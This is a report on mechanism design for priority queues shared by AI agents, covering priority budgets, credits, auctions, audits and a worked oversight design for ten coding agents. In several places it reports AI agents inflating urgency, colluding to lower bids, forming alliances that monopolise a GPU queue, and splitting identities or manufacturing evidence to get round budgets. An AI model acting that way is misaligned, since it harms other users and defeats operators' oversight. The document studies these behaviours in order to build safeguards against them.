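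In the general version, the agents face $K$ copies of the same decision. Each agent must mark as urgent the share of its requests that it expects to be urgent, for example exactly 20%, and the scheduler treats these reports as true. As $K$ grows, each agent's average benefit approaches what it would be if everyone were honest. An agent can secure nearly that much by being as truthful as the quota allows, whatever the others do.

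The proof has two parts. First, over many decisions, an agent's actual needs will closely match the expected frequencies, so the quota rarely forces it to lie. Second, an agent can't gain by swapping its reports on two requests, because the scheduler already uses the reports efficiently, which rules out any swap that would make the agent better off without hurting anyone else.

Jackson and Sonnenschein put the share of forced lies on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$. This fits the table above, where making the period four times as long halves the share of urgent requests without a flag. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, that one bound in the original paper was too tight. The theorem still holds with a looser bound, and the share of lies still approaches zero as $K$ grows.

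The assumptions are demanding for a queue of AI agents. The operator must know how often each agent's requests are urgent. Needs must be independent across agents and across requests, and each agent's total benefit must be the sum of its benefits from individual requests. When decisions are spread over time, the agents must be patient. An outage breaks independence, and so does a delayed job that makes the next job urgent.

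Outages also cause problems for the theorem's defence against collusion. With three or more agents, the rule identifies groups whose reports agree more closely than independent reports would, and replaces those reports with random ones. Honest agents that all report the same outage would therefore look like colluders.

### Wartime ratings and the Controlled Materials Plan

The United States tried both unlimited priority labels and fixed quantities during the Second World War. At first the government mainly ranked orders. War Production Board (1942), a list of the rules then in force, describes "preference rating orders", which helped manufacturers get materials or parts for war or essential civilian production. Suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. The early scale ran from A-1-a, the highest rating, to A-10.

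There was no limit on how many orders could hold the top rating, and soon too many did. In 1942 officials added a new series, AA-1 to AA-4, above the old top rating, with AAA reserved for emergencies. An order rated A-1-a then ranked below several other grades, although its own rating hadn't changed. Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, part of the official history of the atomic bomb project, describes the steps the project took to keep up with the "gradual inflation of priorities that took place throughout the war period".

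As in Google's race to the top, this could happen without anyone lying. A rating could move an order up the line but couldn't produce more steel. By the summer of 1942, shortages were stopping some assembly lines, and on 4 July the government had to cut back its shipbuilding programme for lack of steel plate, valves, turbines and engines.

The government published its remedy, the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), on 2 November 1942. The plan covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium. It took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Fourteen "claimant agencies", including the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, the Lend-Lease office and the Office of Civilian Supply, received fixed allotments of these metals each quarter. The agencies then divided their allotments among their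 own programmes. An agency that wanted more steel for tanks had to take it from something else it was building, so it had to decide which of its own needs came first.

The plan may deserve less credit for breaking the bottlenecks than textbook histories commonly give it. American arms production had already grown enormously by July 1943, new plants were still opening, and ratings remained in use alongside the allotments.

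Allotments don't remove the reason to exaggerate, since an agency can overstate its needs before each quarterly division. The plan's instructions dealt with "bills of materials", which list what goes into each product, and officials could check requests against these lists. People who run a scheduler for AI agents face the same choice when its "urgent" class fills up. They can add a "critical" class above it, which repeats what happened with the AA ratings, or they can limit how many urgent claims each operator can make, so that the operator has to choose which tasks to mark urgent.

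### Credits that circulate

A flag has a fixed value, so an agent can't show that one urgent request matters more than another. Credits allow finer distinctions because an agent can decide how many to bid. In a "karma" scheme, agents bid credits that they can't buy or sell for money, and the credits circulate among them.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with cars that meet at a junction. Two cars have 9 credits each. The one in a hurry bids 6 and the other bids 2. The higher bidder goes first and gives up its 6 credits. The system then shares out the credits that all winners gave up in that round. If each car's share is 3, the winner ends up with 6 credits and the car that waited has 12. At the next junction, the car that waited is in a hurry and has enough credits to bid high.

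Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues proved in an earlier paper, *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), that such a scheme has a stationary equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its bidding habits, and the spread of balances stays the same from round to round. They didn't prove that this equilibrium is unique or that agents will learn to reach it.

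In a computed example, agents usually gained 1 from going first but occasionally gained 10, and they could often see an urgent need coming. In equilibrium, agents that gave enough weight to the future saved credits for those occasions. The result came close to what a planner who knew every agent's urgency could achieve, and the agents took turns more evenly than they would under such a planner.

The scheme worked badly for agents that ignored the future. They bid everything they had each time, and when the winner paid the loser directly, all the credits ended up with one agent at a time while the rest had nothing to bid. Sharing each payment among all the agents reduced this problem. Agents that valued the distant future as much as the present bid one credit when their need was urgent and nothing otherwise, however many credits they had. But many agents with urgent needs then had no credits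 while others held large balances.

### How people used the credits

The 2024 experiment tested whether people could use karma. It had 400 online participants in 20 groups of 20, who played 50 rounds for money. Each person started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In every round, the computer paired people at random and told each how much they would gain by winning. In half of the groups, the gain was 1 or 5 with equal probability, and in the rest it was 1 with a 75% probability or 9 with a 25% probability. Some people could bid any number of credits, while others could bid only half their balance or nothing.

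Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than they would have under random allocation. The results ranged from 0.87% worse to 17.26% better. About 90% of participants gained, and most of the lowest-scoring tenth had stopped playing.

These gains were less than a fifth of what was possible. Always serving the person with the greater need would have beaten chance by about 33% when the high value was 5 and by 50% when it was 9, but the groups averaged 5.2% and 9.5%. The main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. The median bid was 3 credits in low-value rounds and 4 in high-value ones. The lowest scorers bid about the same in both.

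Training or skill seems to matter a lot. Elokda and colleagues also ran one version with 28 graduate students from a game theory class, whose median gain was 36.65%, compared with 12.86% for the online participants. Language models might bid like either group or like neither.

The simpler bidding rule did as well as the full one. This suggests that an operator could start by letting agents choose only whether to bid, at least where urgency has two broad levels.

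### Food banks that bid for food

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks, has used a similar scheme since July 2005. Before that, food banks waited in a queue, and the one at the front was offered a truckload of food and had four to six hours to accept. A refusal counted as an acceptance, so the food bank lost its place either way. The charity didn't know what food banks already had, and it once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, whose warehouse was full of them.

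In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, Prendergast (2017) describes the replacement, which he helped design. Food banks now bid for truckloads in two sealed auctions each weekday, using a currency called shares that has no other use. Each night, the charity redistributes the shares that winners spent that day, in proportion to a measure of poverty in each food bank's area. Food banks can save shares, but one that holds 200,000 gets no more. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest, and must put at least half of their future nightly shares toward repayment.

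The prices showed preferences the charity could hardly have guessed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already got plenty of produce from local donors.

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also collected food from closer by, which saved another $16 million a year. Food donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, although the reform may not account for all of the increase.

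Altmann's *Choice by Design* used detailed bidding records and a different method, and found a gain equivalent to 32.7% more food. In its simulations, 87.9% of food banks were better off on average. Only 36% of the improvement came from letting food banks show how strongly they wanted a load, while 48% came from offering many loads at once, so that they could compare loads before deciding. A scheduler for AI agents could probably get some of that benefit just by collecting requests for a few minutes and allocating slots together.

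Altmann also found that food banks were about three times more willing to accept a given load under the old queue, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. Agents that can't predict when they will next be served may similarly claim whatever they can get.

The food bank reform is the best field evidence for a priority budget. It shows that organisations can ration a made-up currency sensibly for years, but it didn't have to stop exaggeration, because food banks couldn't gain by exaggerating under the old system. Prendergast thinks the rationing worked because food banks expect to use the system indefinitely, and because so much food arrives each day that a food bank that misses out rarely waits long for something suitable. Many AI agents can't expect to keep using the same system or to get another suitable resource soon after missing out.

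### Designing a budget for AI agents

Flags are easier to explain than credits and make it obvious when an agent has run out, but the operator has to know roughly how many each agent needs. The karma study also included simulated agents that used flags as truthfully as possible but received the wrong number, such as 12 for 50 rounds when they needed 25. These agents still achieved about half of the possible gain. That was more than the real participants achieved with karma, though the comparison favours flags because the simulated agents made no mistakes. Credits work better when nobody knows how often needs are urgent, because the bids needed to win rise and fall with demand.

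The operator will want to adjust budgets as it learns more, and agents can exploit that. If next month's budget depends on this month's use, an agent has a reason to use all of its budget now. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, studied a related weakness in systems that update an internal price after every request. In their simulations, simple learning programs (not language models) learned to misreport demand to shift later prices in their favour. Part of the remedy was to hold the price fixed for long stretches, which an operator can imitate by changing budgets rarely and basing the changes on audited need. The remedy also charged agents for what they received.

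Letting agents carry unused flags into the next period removes much of the reason to waste them before the current one ends. A cap like Feeding America's keeps the savings from growing without limit. Borrowing helps an agent that has bad luck early on, and food banks came to rely on it. From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used credit. But an agent that may disappear before it repays should not be able to borrow unless its operator takes over the debt.

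Letting agents transfer flags could cut the shortfall, because one agent's spare flags would cover another's emergencies, but it would also make it easier to form alliances like the one in Huang and colleagues' GPU queue. Joint bids are a more limited alternative. Feeding America lets several small food banks bid together for one truckload, and a scheduler could let agents combine their credits for a job they all need.

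Finally, the operator can reserve some slots for urgent requests from agents with no flags left, and check each of those claims before serving it. In the ten-agent example, honest agents would make about 11 such appeals in 50 hours, so the operator would check about 11 claims instead of all 100 flagged requests. An outage would produce far more appeals, so the operator also needs a plan for outages, such as having a person suspend the budgets and set the order directly. Agents can also use appeals to get around the budget, as may have happened with exceptions in American heart transplantation. Food banks could appeal to a fairness committee for extra shares, but by 2017 none had done so.

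### How budgets fail

An operator can see some failures in its own records. The signs below follow from how budgets work, and nobody appears to have tested them on a live queue of agents.

| Failure | What the records would show | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Large balances, even among agents whose urgent requests are waiting | Cap balances, or take back a small part of large ones |
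| Spree at the end of a period | Many more flagged requests in the last hours, mostly for routine work | Allow limited carry-over, or end agents' periods at different times |
| Budget too small | The agent runs out early in period after period, and audits confirm its claims | Raise its budget |
| Inflation despite the budget | The agent runs out early, and audits find mostly routine requests | Leave the budget alone |
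| Splitting | Many little-used agents under one operator, each spending its own flags | Give one budget to the operator |

Under the plan described earlier, a sensible agent should use its spare flags on routine requests just before its period ends. If all ten agents' periods end together, about 11 spare flags are used this way in the last few hours, and any urgent request made then competes with more flagged requests than usual. Ending one agent's period every five hours spreads the spare flags out.

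In Elokda and colleagues' simulations, patient agents hoarded credits, which put impatient agents at a disadvantage. The researchers corrected this with a small tax that rose with the square of an agent's balance, and they shared out the proceeds equally. An agent with 10 credits paid half a credit per round, while one with 20 paid 2.

**Unequal need is a harder problem,** because equal budgets treat an agent with many real emergencies like one that exaggerates. The same simulations included a minority of agents with urgent needs half of the time, while the others had them 10% of the time. When these high-need agents made up a tenth of the population, they won 43.6% of their contests and the others won 50.7%. A planner who knew everyone's urgency would have let the high-need agents win 68%. The researchers regard this limit as a strength, since an agent can't get more by having (or claiming)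 urgent needs more often. But it would be a serious fault if a hospital's agent shared a queue with a marketing firm's.

Feeding America deals with unequal need by setting budgets according to poverty figures, which food banks don't control. An operator could likewise give more flags to an agent that looks after live services. Someone would then have to judge how much each agent needs, but only once per period instead of for every request.

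A budget doesn't limit an agent that can split into several if each new agent gets its own flags. One agent that becomes five has 50 flags for its 50 requests. Circulating credits also reward idle accounts, which receive a share of what others spend. In the experiment, people who stopped playing gradually accumulated the maximum of 18 credits. An operator could register agents, leave them idle until it needs their balances, and then send its urgent requests through them. Having the operator hold the budget prevents this for the same reason that it stops agents from escaping penalties under new names.

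Some honest agents will still run out of flags. With ten flags for 50 requests, an agent has at least three more urgent requests than flags in about 19% of periods, so this happens to roughly two agents out of ten each period. An urgent request without a flag goes early only about a quarter of the time, which is worse than if every agent inflated. The same is true of an urgent request with no visible mark under a fixed rule.

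A budget also makes urgency flags harder to interpret. An agent that leaves an urgent request unflagged may have no flags left, or may be saving its last one for something more urgent. Without a private log of the agent's own urgency estimates, like the one suggested earlier for detecting inflation, an agent that rations its flags carefully looks as if it has misjudged its own needs.

### Agents that don't remember

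Many AI agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones, but they can still ration their priority. In the karma equilibrium, an agent's bid depends only on its current balance and its current urgency (which may include knowing that a bigger need is coming). The scheduler can keep the balance and show it to the agent with each request. To ration flags, the agent also needs to know how many requests are left in the period and how often they tend to be urgent, and its operator can supply both.

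A more basic difficulty is that the agent needs a reason to save its flags. In the ten-agent example, an agent with one flag left and a routine request benefits from saving the flag only if its chance of shutting down before its next request is below about 44%. An agent that a user starts for a single request loses nothing by flagging it, so it always will. The simulated agents that ignored the future likewise bid everything at once. Instructions to save flags for later tasks might change this, but an agent judged only on its own task has little reason to follow them.

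The budget should therefore belong to whoever will still be using the queue next month, usually the operator. Its agents can report their urgency to a program that holds the flags and decides which requests deserve one. The agents have little reason to exaggerate unless the operator judges each one only on its own speed. Elokda and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for people, in which a person decides whether to bid and a program works out how much.

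The karma experiment tested people, and the simulations used mathematical agents or simple learning programs, so this evidence doesn't show how well language models ration a budget. An operator could test this inexpensively by giving copies of an agent the same series of requests with different balances and different amounts of time left. An agent that rations should flag fewer routine requests when it has few flags and the period is long. If the balance makes no difference, the operator should have a program decide when to use the flags instead.

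## Charging for priority

A priority budget limits how often an operator can claim urgency, while a price allows any number of claims but charges the operator for each one. A claim then means that going first is worth at least the price to the operator. Nobody has to check this, because an operator that overstates what going first is worth pays too much.

Suppose the scheduler in the ten-agent example charges for every "urgent" label. Depending on what the other nine agents do, the label is worth 0.8 to 1.71 units to an agent with a routine request and 4 to 8.57 units to one with an urgent request. At any price between 1.71 and 4 units, each agent therefore does best to label honestly, whatever the others do, and the early slots are again worth 23.7 units an hour. Unlike the cost of a check, the payments aren't lost, because whoever runs the queue can spend them on more capacity.

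A price below that range removes only part of the inflation. If the urgent label costs 1 unit, an agent with a routine request still gains by using the label when the others are honest, but loses when all nine use it. The range exists because the example gives every operator the same two values. Real operators' values differ, and the scheduler has no information about how much.

### What model providers sell

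Most major model providers sell priority through two or three fixed-price tiers, as Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference Auctions*. OpenAI's faster tier costs more per token than standard processing, and customers can choose it for each request. It was called Priority processing until 30 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*. xAI sells a similar tier. Its *Advanced API Usage* says that xAI schedules these requests ahead of standard ones when it has priority capacity, and that every response states which tier the request got. Mistral's *Priority Tier* is open only to entitled organisations, each with its own rate limit. Anthropic's *Service tiers* now describes its tiers as "legacy", and Anthropic offers priority only to organisations that already have a capacity commitment.

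A premium per token makes it more expensive to prioritise a long request than a short one, which is reasonable because a long request usually delays other customers more. But the provider can't necessarily tell from the premium which requests are urgent. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, a customer can make the faster tier the default for a whole project, and Microsoft offers a similar setting for a whole deployment. A routine clean-up then gets the same priority as an urgent fix. The same problem arose on Google's network when one priority class covered a whole application.

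Providers also limit how fast a customer can move traffic into the faster, more expensive tier. Microsoft's limit applies when traffic grows by more than 50% in less than 15 minutes. OpenAI advises customers to shift traffic over hours and to keep large batch jobs out of Fast mode. These limits protect other customers from sudden surges, but a real emergency can also cause a surge. If a company's agents all switch to the faster tier during an outage, some of their requests may get only standard service.

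### An auction with three requests

With only two or three prices, an operator can't show that one urgent request matters much more than another. Harris and colleagues propose an auction instead. The provider collects waiting requests into a batch, and each user bids the value to them of moving a request from the back of the batch to the front. Harris and colleagues assume that this value rises evenly with each place gained, so in a batch of three, the middle place is worth half as much as the first.

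Suppose A, B and C each have one request and bid $6, $4 and $1. The auction serves them in that order, and each pays the loss its bid causes the others, the same principle as the pivot charge in audited scoring. If A had bid nothing, B would have gone first and C second, for a combined value of $4.50. With A first, the combined value to B and C is $2, so A pays the difference of $2.50.

| User | Value of first place | Place | Value received | Payment | Net gain |
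|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | First | $6.00 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| B | $4 | Second | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| C | $1 | Last | $0 | $0 | $0 |

B can't gain by exaggerating. If it bids $7, it goes first but pays $3.50 for a place worth $4, so its net gain falls from $1.50 to $0.50. If it bids less than C, it goes last and gains nothing. A user's bid affects what it pays only by changing the order, and a truthful bid gives that user the best combination of place and payment. This holds for any number of requests in a single batch, whatever the others bid.

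Serving requests in strict order of bid would waste computing power. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long document, and a server can reuse its work on that text if it handles those requests one after another. The auction therefore keeps such requests together and ranks each group by its average bid. If A and C begin with the same text, their average bid is $3.50, so B goes first with its $4 bid. The total value falls from $8 to $7.

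Harris and colleagues tested the auction on a queue of 1,024 requests for a language model running on one GPU. They drew the values at random and assumed truthful bids. When the values were independent, the auction raised total value by 12% to 18.6% over an order that also kept similar requests together but ignored bids. The server reused just as much work, and the average wait for a first word of output hardly changed. In one test, serving requests strictly by bid increased that wait from 46 to 559 seconds.

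The gain depends on having many requests to choose from. In one set of tests, it was only 1% with batches of 32, compared with 12% when the whole queue formed one batch. But larger batches delay output. When one request arrived each second, the average wait was 45 seconds with batches of 64 and 328 seconds with batches of 512, mostly because requests had to wait for the batch to fill. The auction is therefore most useful when a long queue already exists.

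The proof that honesty is best also assumes that users don't change the wording of their requests. In the three-user example, A could add a meaningless first line to its prompt so that it no longer shared an opening with C. A would then go first, and its net gain would rise from $2.50 to $3.50. Discounts for reused text, which OpenAI and xAI offer, give users some reason not to do this.

### Why a spending limit lowers bids

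Truthful bidding is best in each batch only if money spent now doesn't reduce what the user can spend later. Suppose A has $25 for 20 batches, all like the one in the table. If it bids $6 each time, it runs out of money after ten batches, with a total net gain of $35. If it bids $3, it takes second place in every batch, pays $0.50 each time and gains $50 in total.

Harris and colleagues designed a program that makes this adjustment automatically. It bids

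$$\text{bid} = \frac{\text{value}}{1+\mu},$$

where $\mu$ rises after the user spends more than its target for a batch and falls after it spends less. If $\mu$ is 1, each dollar spent also uses up a dollar's worth of later opportunities, so the program bids half the true value. Over many batches, it does nearly as well on average as a user who knew every later bid in advance, provided that demand follows a stable pattern. An outage would break that assumption.

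Cutting bids does harm when some users cut by a larger proportion than others, because equal cuts leave the order unchanged. If A bids $3 and B still bids $4, B goes first even though A's request is worth more. In a simulation with 60 batches, uneven cuts reduced total value by about 10% compared with a single auction. They also make bids harder to interpret, because a low bid may mean that the request can wait or that the user is short of money.

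### Agents that learn to bid less

The bids in those experiments came from a formula, so the results don't show how language models would bid. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share proportional to it. When agents were prompted to consider only the current round, their bids settled where game theory predicts.

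In another version, the agents played ten rounds and read in the prompt that they would all save money by lowering their bids together. In one two-agent game, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent. Each began by bidding 0.5 and received half of it, for a net gain of 0.5. One then cut its bid to 0.1 and kept it there, reasoning that both would gain 0.9 if the other agent did the same.

The prompt practically described the scheme, so the experiment shows only that agents can carry it out. There is some evidence that they might also think of such a scheme themselves. Huang and colleagues simulated three sellers of identical goods who could send one another messages. Prices rose over time or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs, although no prompt mentioned collusion. Three of those four runs used a prompt that gave the sellers a patient personality focused on long-term rewards.

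Agents could collude cheaply in an auction like the one above. B could lower its bid from $4 to $1.01 and still get second place for $0.50, while A's payment would fall from $2.50 to about $1. A could return the favour in a later batch. Harris and colleagues leave collusion for future work. For a scheduler, the lost revenue matters less than the lost information. If agents agree to make the same low bid, the scheduler can no longer tell whose request is most urgent, just as when every agent says "urgent".

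Yao and colleagues found that cooperation broke down when agents differed greatly in how much they valued the resource and, in games with more than two agents, when each agent could see only the total of all the actions. A scheduler may therefore make collusion harder by publishing the total or the price but keeping individual bids secret.

### Prices that follow the queue

A fixed price can't adjust to a sudden rise in demand. *Rajomon* (Xing, Giannoukos and colleagues, 2025) tested a moving price on microservices, small programs that call one another to complete a task. Each client receives tokens at a set rate and attaches some of them to every request. When requests wait too long at a service, the service raises its price in proportion to the excess delay and drops requests that carry too few tokens. Replies carry the new price back to clients, and those without enough tokens stop sending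 requests. The system therefore wastes less work on requests that a later service would have dropped.

In high-load tests, Rajomon cut the delay of the slowest requests by 78% and completed 45% more requests on time than the best earlier methods. It recovered within a second after a surge in demand. A similar price could discourage agents from flooding a queue, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, because each repeated request would use up tokens.

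But Rajomon doesn't identify urgent requests, because its tokens are free and clients attach a random number of them to each request. Xing and colleagues chose random amounts because if clients spent all their tokens, their requests would carry similar numbers and the services couldn't decide which to drop. The results show that a moving price can control overload quickly. To find the most urgent requests as well, a scheduler would have to let agents choose how much to spend, which would again give them a reason to bid strategically.

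### A fee for moving up the GPU queue

In one version of the GPU queue that Huang and colleagues simulated, an agent had to pay $80 to move another agent to the front. Each agent began with $180, exactly enough for a six-hour first stage at the cheap rate, and earned $500 for completing that stage.

Without the fee, A and C both tended to finish their jobs, but with it their alliance ended sooner. A ran its first stage, C ran its first, and A ran its second. A then had no reason to pay for another favour, so C never finished its job. Huang and colleagues report fewer cases of "monopolization" with the fee but give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

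The fee doesn't seem to have helped B, the agent the alliance shut out. A and C had already used 16 of the 20 cheap hours, and the remaining four were too few for B's first stage. At the higher rate that stage cost $900, and B had $180. A run counts as monopolisation only if some of the agents use the entire cheap period, which may be why the fee appeared to reduce monopolisation. Under these rules, the fee reduced the number of agents that finished their jobs from two to one.

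### Money measures wealth as well as need

A serious objection to charging for priority is that rich operators can pay more for a small benefit than poor ones can for a large one. Suppose most operators in the ten-agent example would pay $1 for each unit of benefit from early service, and an "urgent" label costs $3. A rich operator that would pay $3 per unit gains by buying the label for every routine request, because each label is worth $4.35 to it. This harms the other agents exactly as much as if its agent were lying. A poor operator that can spend only 30 cents per unit never buys the label, even for an emergency.

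The objection is weaker when the operators are companies and the losses are financial. A price allows the freelancer's tax deadline and the factory's stopped production line to be compared in money, and even a rich company has little reason to pay more than a delay would cost it. The objection is much stronger if a hospital or a charity shares the queue, because patients or the people the charity helps bear much of the harm from a delay.

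One reply is to give every operator the same amount to spend, which turns the price into a budget. This works best with credits that operators can't buy. However, the amounts may not stay equal. In the GPU queue, A finished its first stage before the others and had $500 while B still had $180. An operator designing such a system should therefore check whether going first makes an agent richer in later rounds.

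Another reply is to cap how much priority each operator can buy. Mistral's separate rate limits could act as such a cap, although Mistral presents them as a condition of access. A cap stops a rich operator from taking every early slot, but it doesn't help poor operators afford those slots.

The objection is much weaker when all the agents belong to one organisation, because every payment comes from the same owner. The organisation can set each department's budget according to the importance of its work. Departments may still waste money they would otherwise lose at the end of the year, much as agents waste spare flags at the end of a period.

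### When the agent doesn't pay the bill

A price deters false urgency only if whoever chooses the priority cares about the cost. Providers bill the customer, not the agent, so an agent told only to finish quickly has reason to choose the faster tier for every request. The developer who sets that tier as a project's default may not see the bill either, and a company that passes its computing costs on to clients has less reason to object to the expense.

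The operator can tell the agent what each tier costs and how much an hour's delay is worth, or give it a spending limit for the task. Letting a program place the bids is probably safer, since a model may ignore the cost or miscalculate. The program still needs an estimate of how much waiting would cost, which the agent could inflate if it supplied the figure, so a person should set it for each type of task.

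An operator can test whether a charge affects an agent by giving copies of it the same requests at different prices. If the copies choose the faster tier equally often when it costs ten times as much, the price isn't influencing them. The test should include both routine and urgent requests, to show whether the price makes the agent give up priority for real emergencies.

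## Choosing and combining safeguards in an agent deployment

Before choosing a safeguard, an operator should find out whether the queue needs urgency labels at all. Agents sometimes fail because they all send requests at once, even though the service could have handled every request. Audits and prices would address this timing problem only indirectly. A shorter queue also leaves agents with less to gain from a false claim.

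### Removing avoidable shortages

The eleven coding agents in the HiveMind example had this problem in April 2026. The eight that finished happened to spread out their requests. Agyemang and colleagues concluded that a five-second gap between starts would have let the other three finish, but they don't report rerunning the agents to confirm it.

HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the model provider. It limits how many requests are open at once, holds requests back when the provider's rate limit is near, and retries failed requests itself. It gradually raises the number of open requests while replies are fast, and halves it when replies slow down or fail. HiveMind was tested with a simulated provider.

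| Simulated test | Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random errors | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| No random errors | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| No random errors | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| No random errors | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Replay of the incident, with random errors | 11 | 73% | 18% |

The simulated agents gave up at the first error that reached them, so the figures without HiveMind are close to a worst case. The team also switched off parts of HiveMind in the replay. Seven of the eleven agents failed without retries, and nine failed with only the limit on open requests. Retrying was bound to matter, because the simulation made 13% of requests fail at random. With everything switched on, no agents failed this time, compared with two in the main test of the same scenario, so a difference of one or two agents means little.

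A central program can handle retries better than individual agents. If ten agents hit a rate limit at once and each retries on its own, they may all hit it again. However, some services already manage their own queues. In the final tests on two local model servers that do this, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind.

Limiting requests can also just shift delay from the GPU to the queue in front of it, as Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*. An operator should therefore measure the total time from an agent's request to its result.

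The Duru scheduler gives priority to agents whose jobs are slowed more than an equal share of the machine would explain. For example, a job that takes 10 minutes on an idle machine and 30 minutes, including waiting, on a shared one has a slowdown of 3. If three jobs were competing throughout, an equal share would have caused the same slowdown, so the job was treated fairly. In tests, Duru reduced the 99th-percentile slowdown, adjusted for competition, by an average of 44.4%, while total output stayed between 92% and 127% of the comparison system's. Agents gain nothing under Duru by declaring urgency, and splitting a job among sub-agents doesn't enlarge its fair share because the whole job counts as one claimant.

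*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how much work each agent needs and serves agents in the order they would finish under equal sharing. In a test with two agents, this cut the average time to finish from 210 to 166 seconds, and neither agent finished later. Across a wider mix of agents, the average was 57.5% lower than under an earlier fair scheduler, though 8% of the agents took longer.

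Neither scheduler accounts for how much harm a delay causes. Under Duru, a routine job that has fallen behind can run before an urgent one that hasn't. If waits are still long enough for this to matter, the operator needs a way to identify urgent jobs.

### Four questions about the queue

The answers to four questions narrow the choice of safeguard. The last column lists evidence a reviewer can ask to see instead of relying on the deployer's word.

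| Question | If yes | If no | Evidence for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one organisation change every agent's instructions? | Judge agents on the total result and set priorities centrally | Build limits or prices into the shared scheduler | A list of agents and who can change or stop each one |
| Can the scheduler read facts that agents can't alter? | Use a fixed rule, with flags for exceptions | Use flags or prices | Write permissions for every record the rule uses |
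| Can a claim wait for a check without serious harm? | Check doubtful claims before service | Start the job and check while it runs, or audit later | Time per check and estimated loss per hour |
| Does an agent keep the same identity for longer than a budget period? | Attach flags and penalties to the agent | Attach them to the operator's account | What happens to an agent's record when it restarts |

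The first question can be hard to answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation from agents whose organisations share a set of rules. It defines an organisation as any unit with its own authority, which can be a single team. Two departments with rival targets may therefore need the safeguards for separate operators, even though one company owns all the agents. The answer can also change without anyone deciding that it should, for example when a supplier starts using its own agent to deal with the company's.

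A scheduler can often use the kind of work to set priority. *AgentRM* (2026) describes a scheduler with separate queues for users' messages, tasks that agents create and background maintenance. Every task starts in the top queue and moves down as it uses more time and resources, so an agent can't keep a task at the top by making it sound important. The scheduler periodically moves long-running tasks back up so that they don't wait forever.

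Agent identities can be very short-lived. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on one codebase over nearly 2,000 sessions. If each session had come with its own budget of flags, the team would have had nearly 2,000 budgets instead of 16.

### Ten coding agents with one owner

Suppose a company runs ten coding agents that share a test cluster and one approver, an engineer who must agree to risky changes. All figures here are illustrative. The agents submit ten test jobs an hour, and there are four early slots. A fifth of the jobs are urgent. Three quarters of urgent jobs and 5% of routine ones carry a visible mark. The agents run 50 hours a week, so they submit 500 jobs in that time.

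The company first tells the agents that it judges them on the team's total result. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents on their individual contributions to a shared task gives them a reason to claim credit deceptively. A company that ranks its agents by finished jobs could create a similar incentive to inflate urgency. The remaining safeguards are for agents that still put their own tasks first.

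| Class | What puts a job there | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Separate monitoring shows that a live service is down, and the job tests the repair | Starts at once, and the approver always reviews it |
| Priority | The job holds up a release that a person scheduled for the next two hours, or the agent spends a flag | Before all routine jobs |
| Routine | Everything else | After the other classes |

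The scheduler picks at random within the priority and routine classes, and each job holds only one place, so agents gain nothing by submitting early or repeatedly. A code change keeps the class of its test job when it reaches the approver, so the agent doesn't have to justify that class again.

Each agent gets four flags a week to use on urgent jobs that have no visible mark. It will have an average of 2.5 such jobs a week, and more than four in about one week in ten. Flags belong to the agent's permanent account, so a restart doesn't renew them and sub-agents have to use their parent's. Agents can't transfer flags, which guards against alliances like the one in Huang and colleagues' GPU queue. The agents' weeks end five hours apart so that they don't all use their spare flags at the same time.

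About five jobs a week enter the emergency lane. An agent can use the lane even without an alarm from the monitoring system, by naming the service and describing the fault. The job starts immediately, and the approver has ten minutes to compare the claim with the monitoring data and the log of recent changes. The approver can stop the job, and a deputy takes over if the approver doesn't respond. After the incident, the approver checks whether an agent caused it. In a large outage, the approver suspends the flags and sets the order of jobs directly.

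An agent without flags can appeal to the approver by stating what will be lost if the job waits an hour and linking to the evidence. The company should expect about 1.6 justified appeals a week across the ten agents. If the approver doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the appeal goes to the deputy. Granting unanswered appeals automatically would encourage agents to appeal whenever the approver was busy.

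Auditors check a random tenth of priority jobs, about 13 a week. They also check ten routine jobs for urgent ones that the rule missed. Flagging a routine job isn't an offence, because the agent has already used up one of its flags. The penalty is for making false statements or creating the facts behind a claim, such as by causing an outage. To avoid punishing honest mistakes, auditors compare each claim with the answer that a copy of the agent gives when nothing is at stake.

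An agent that breaks the rules loses its flags for the following week, and auditors check half of its priority jobs instead of a tenth. It can still appeal, which limits the harm if the auditors were wrong. A week's flags are worth about 20 units to an agent, while a manufactured mark on a routine job gains it about 1.5. When auditors check a tenth of priority jobs, the penalty deters this only if they recognise at least 75% of the manufactured facts they examine. When they check half, 15% is enough. If auditors can't reach 75%, the company should audit more jobs or, better, remove the agents' ability to alter those facts.

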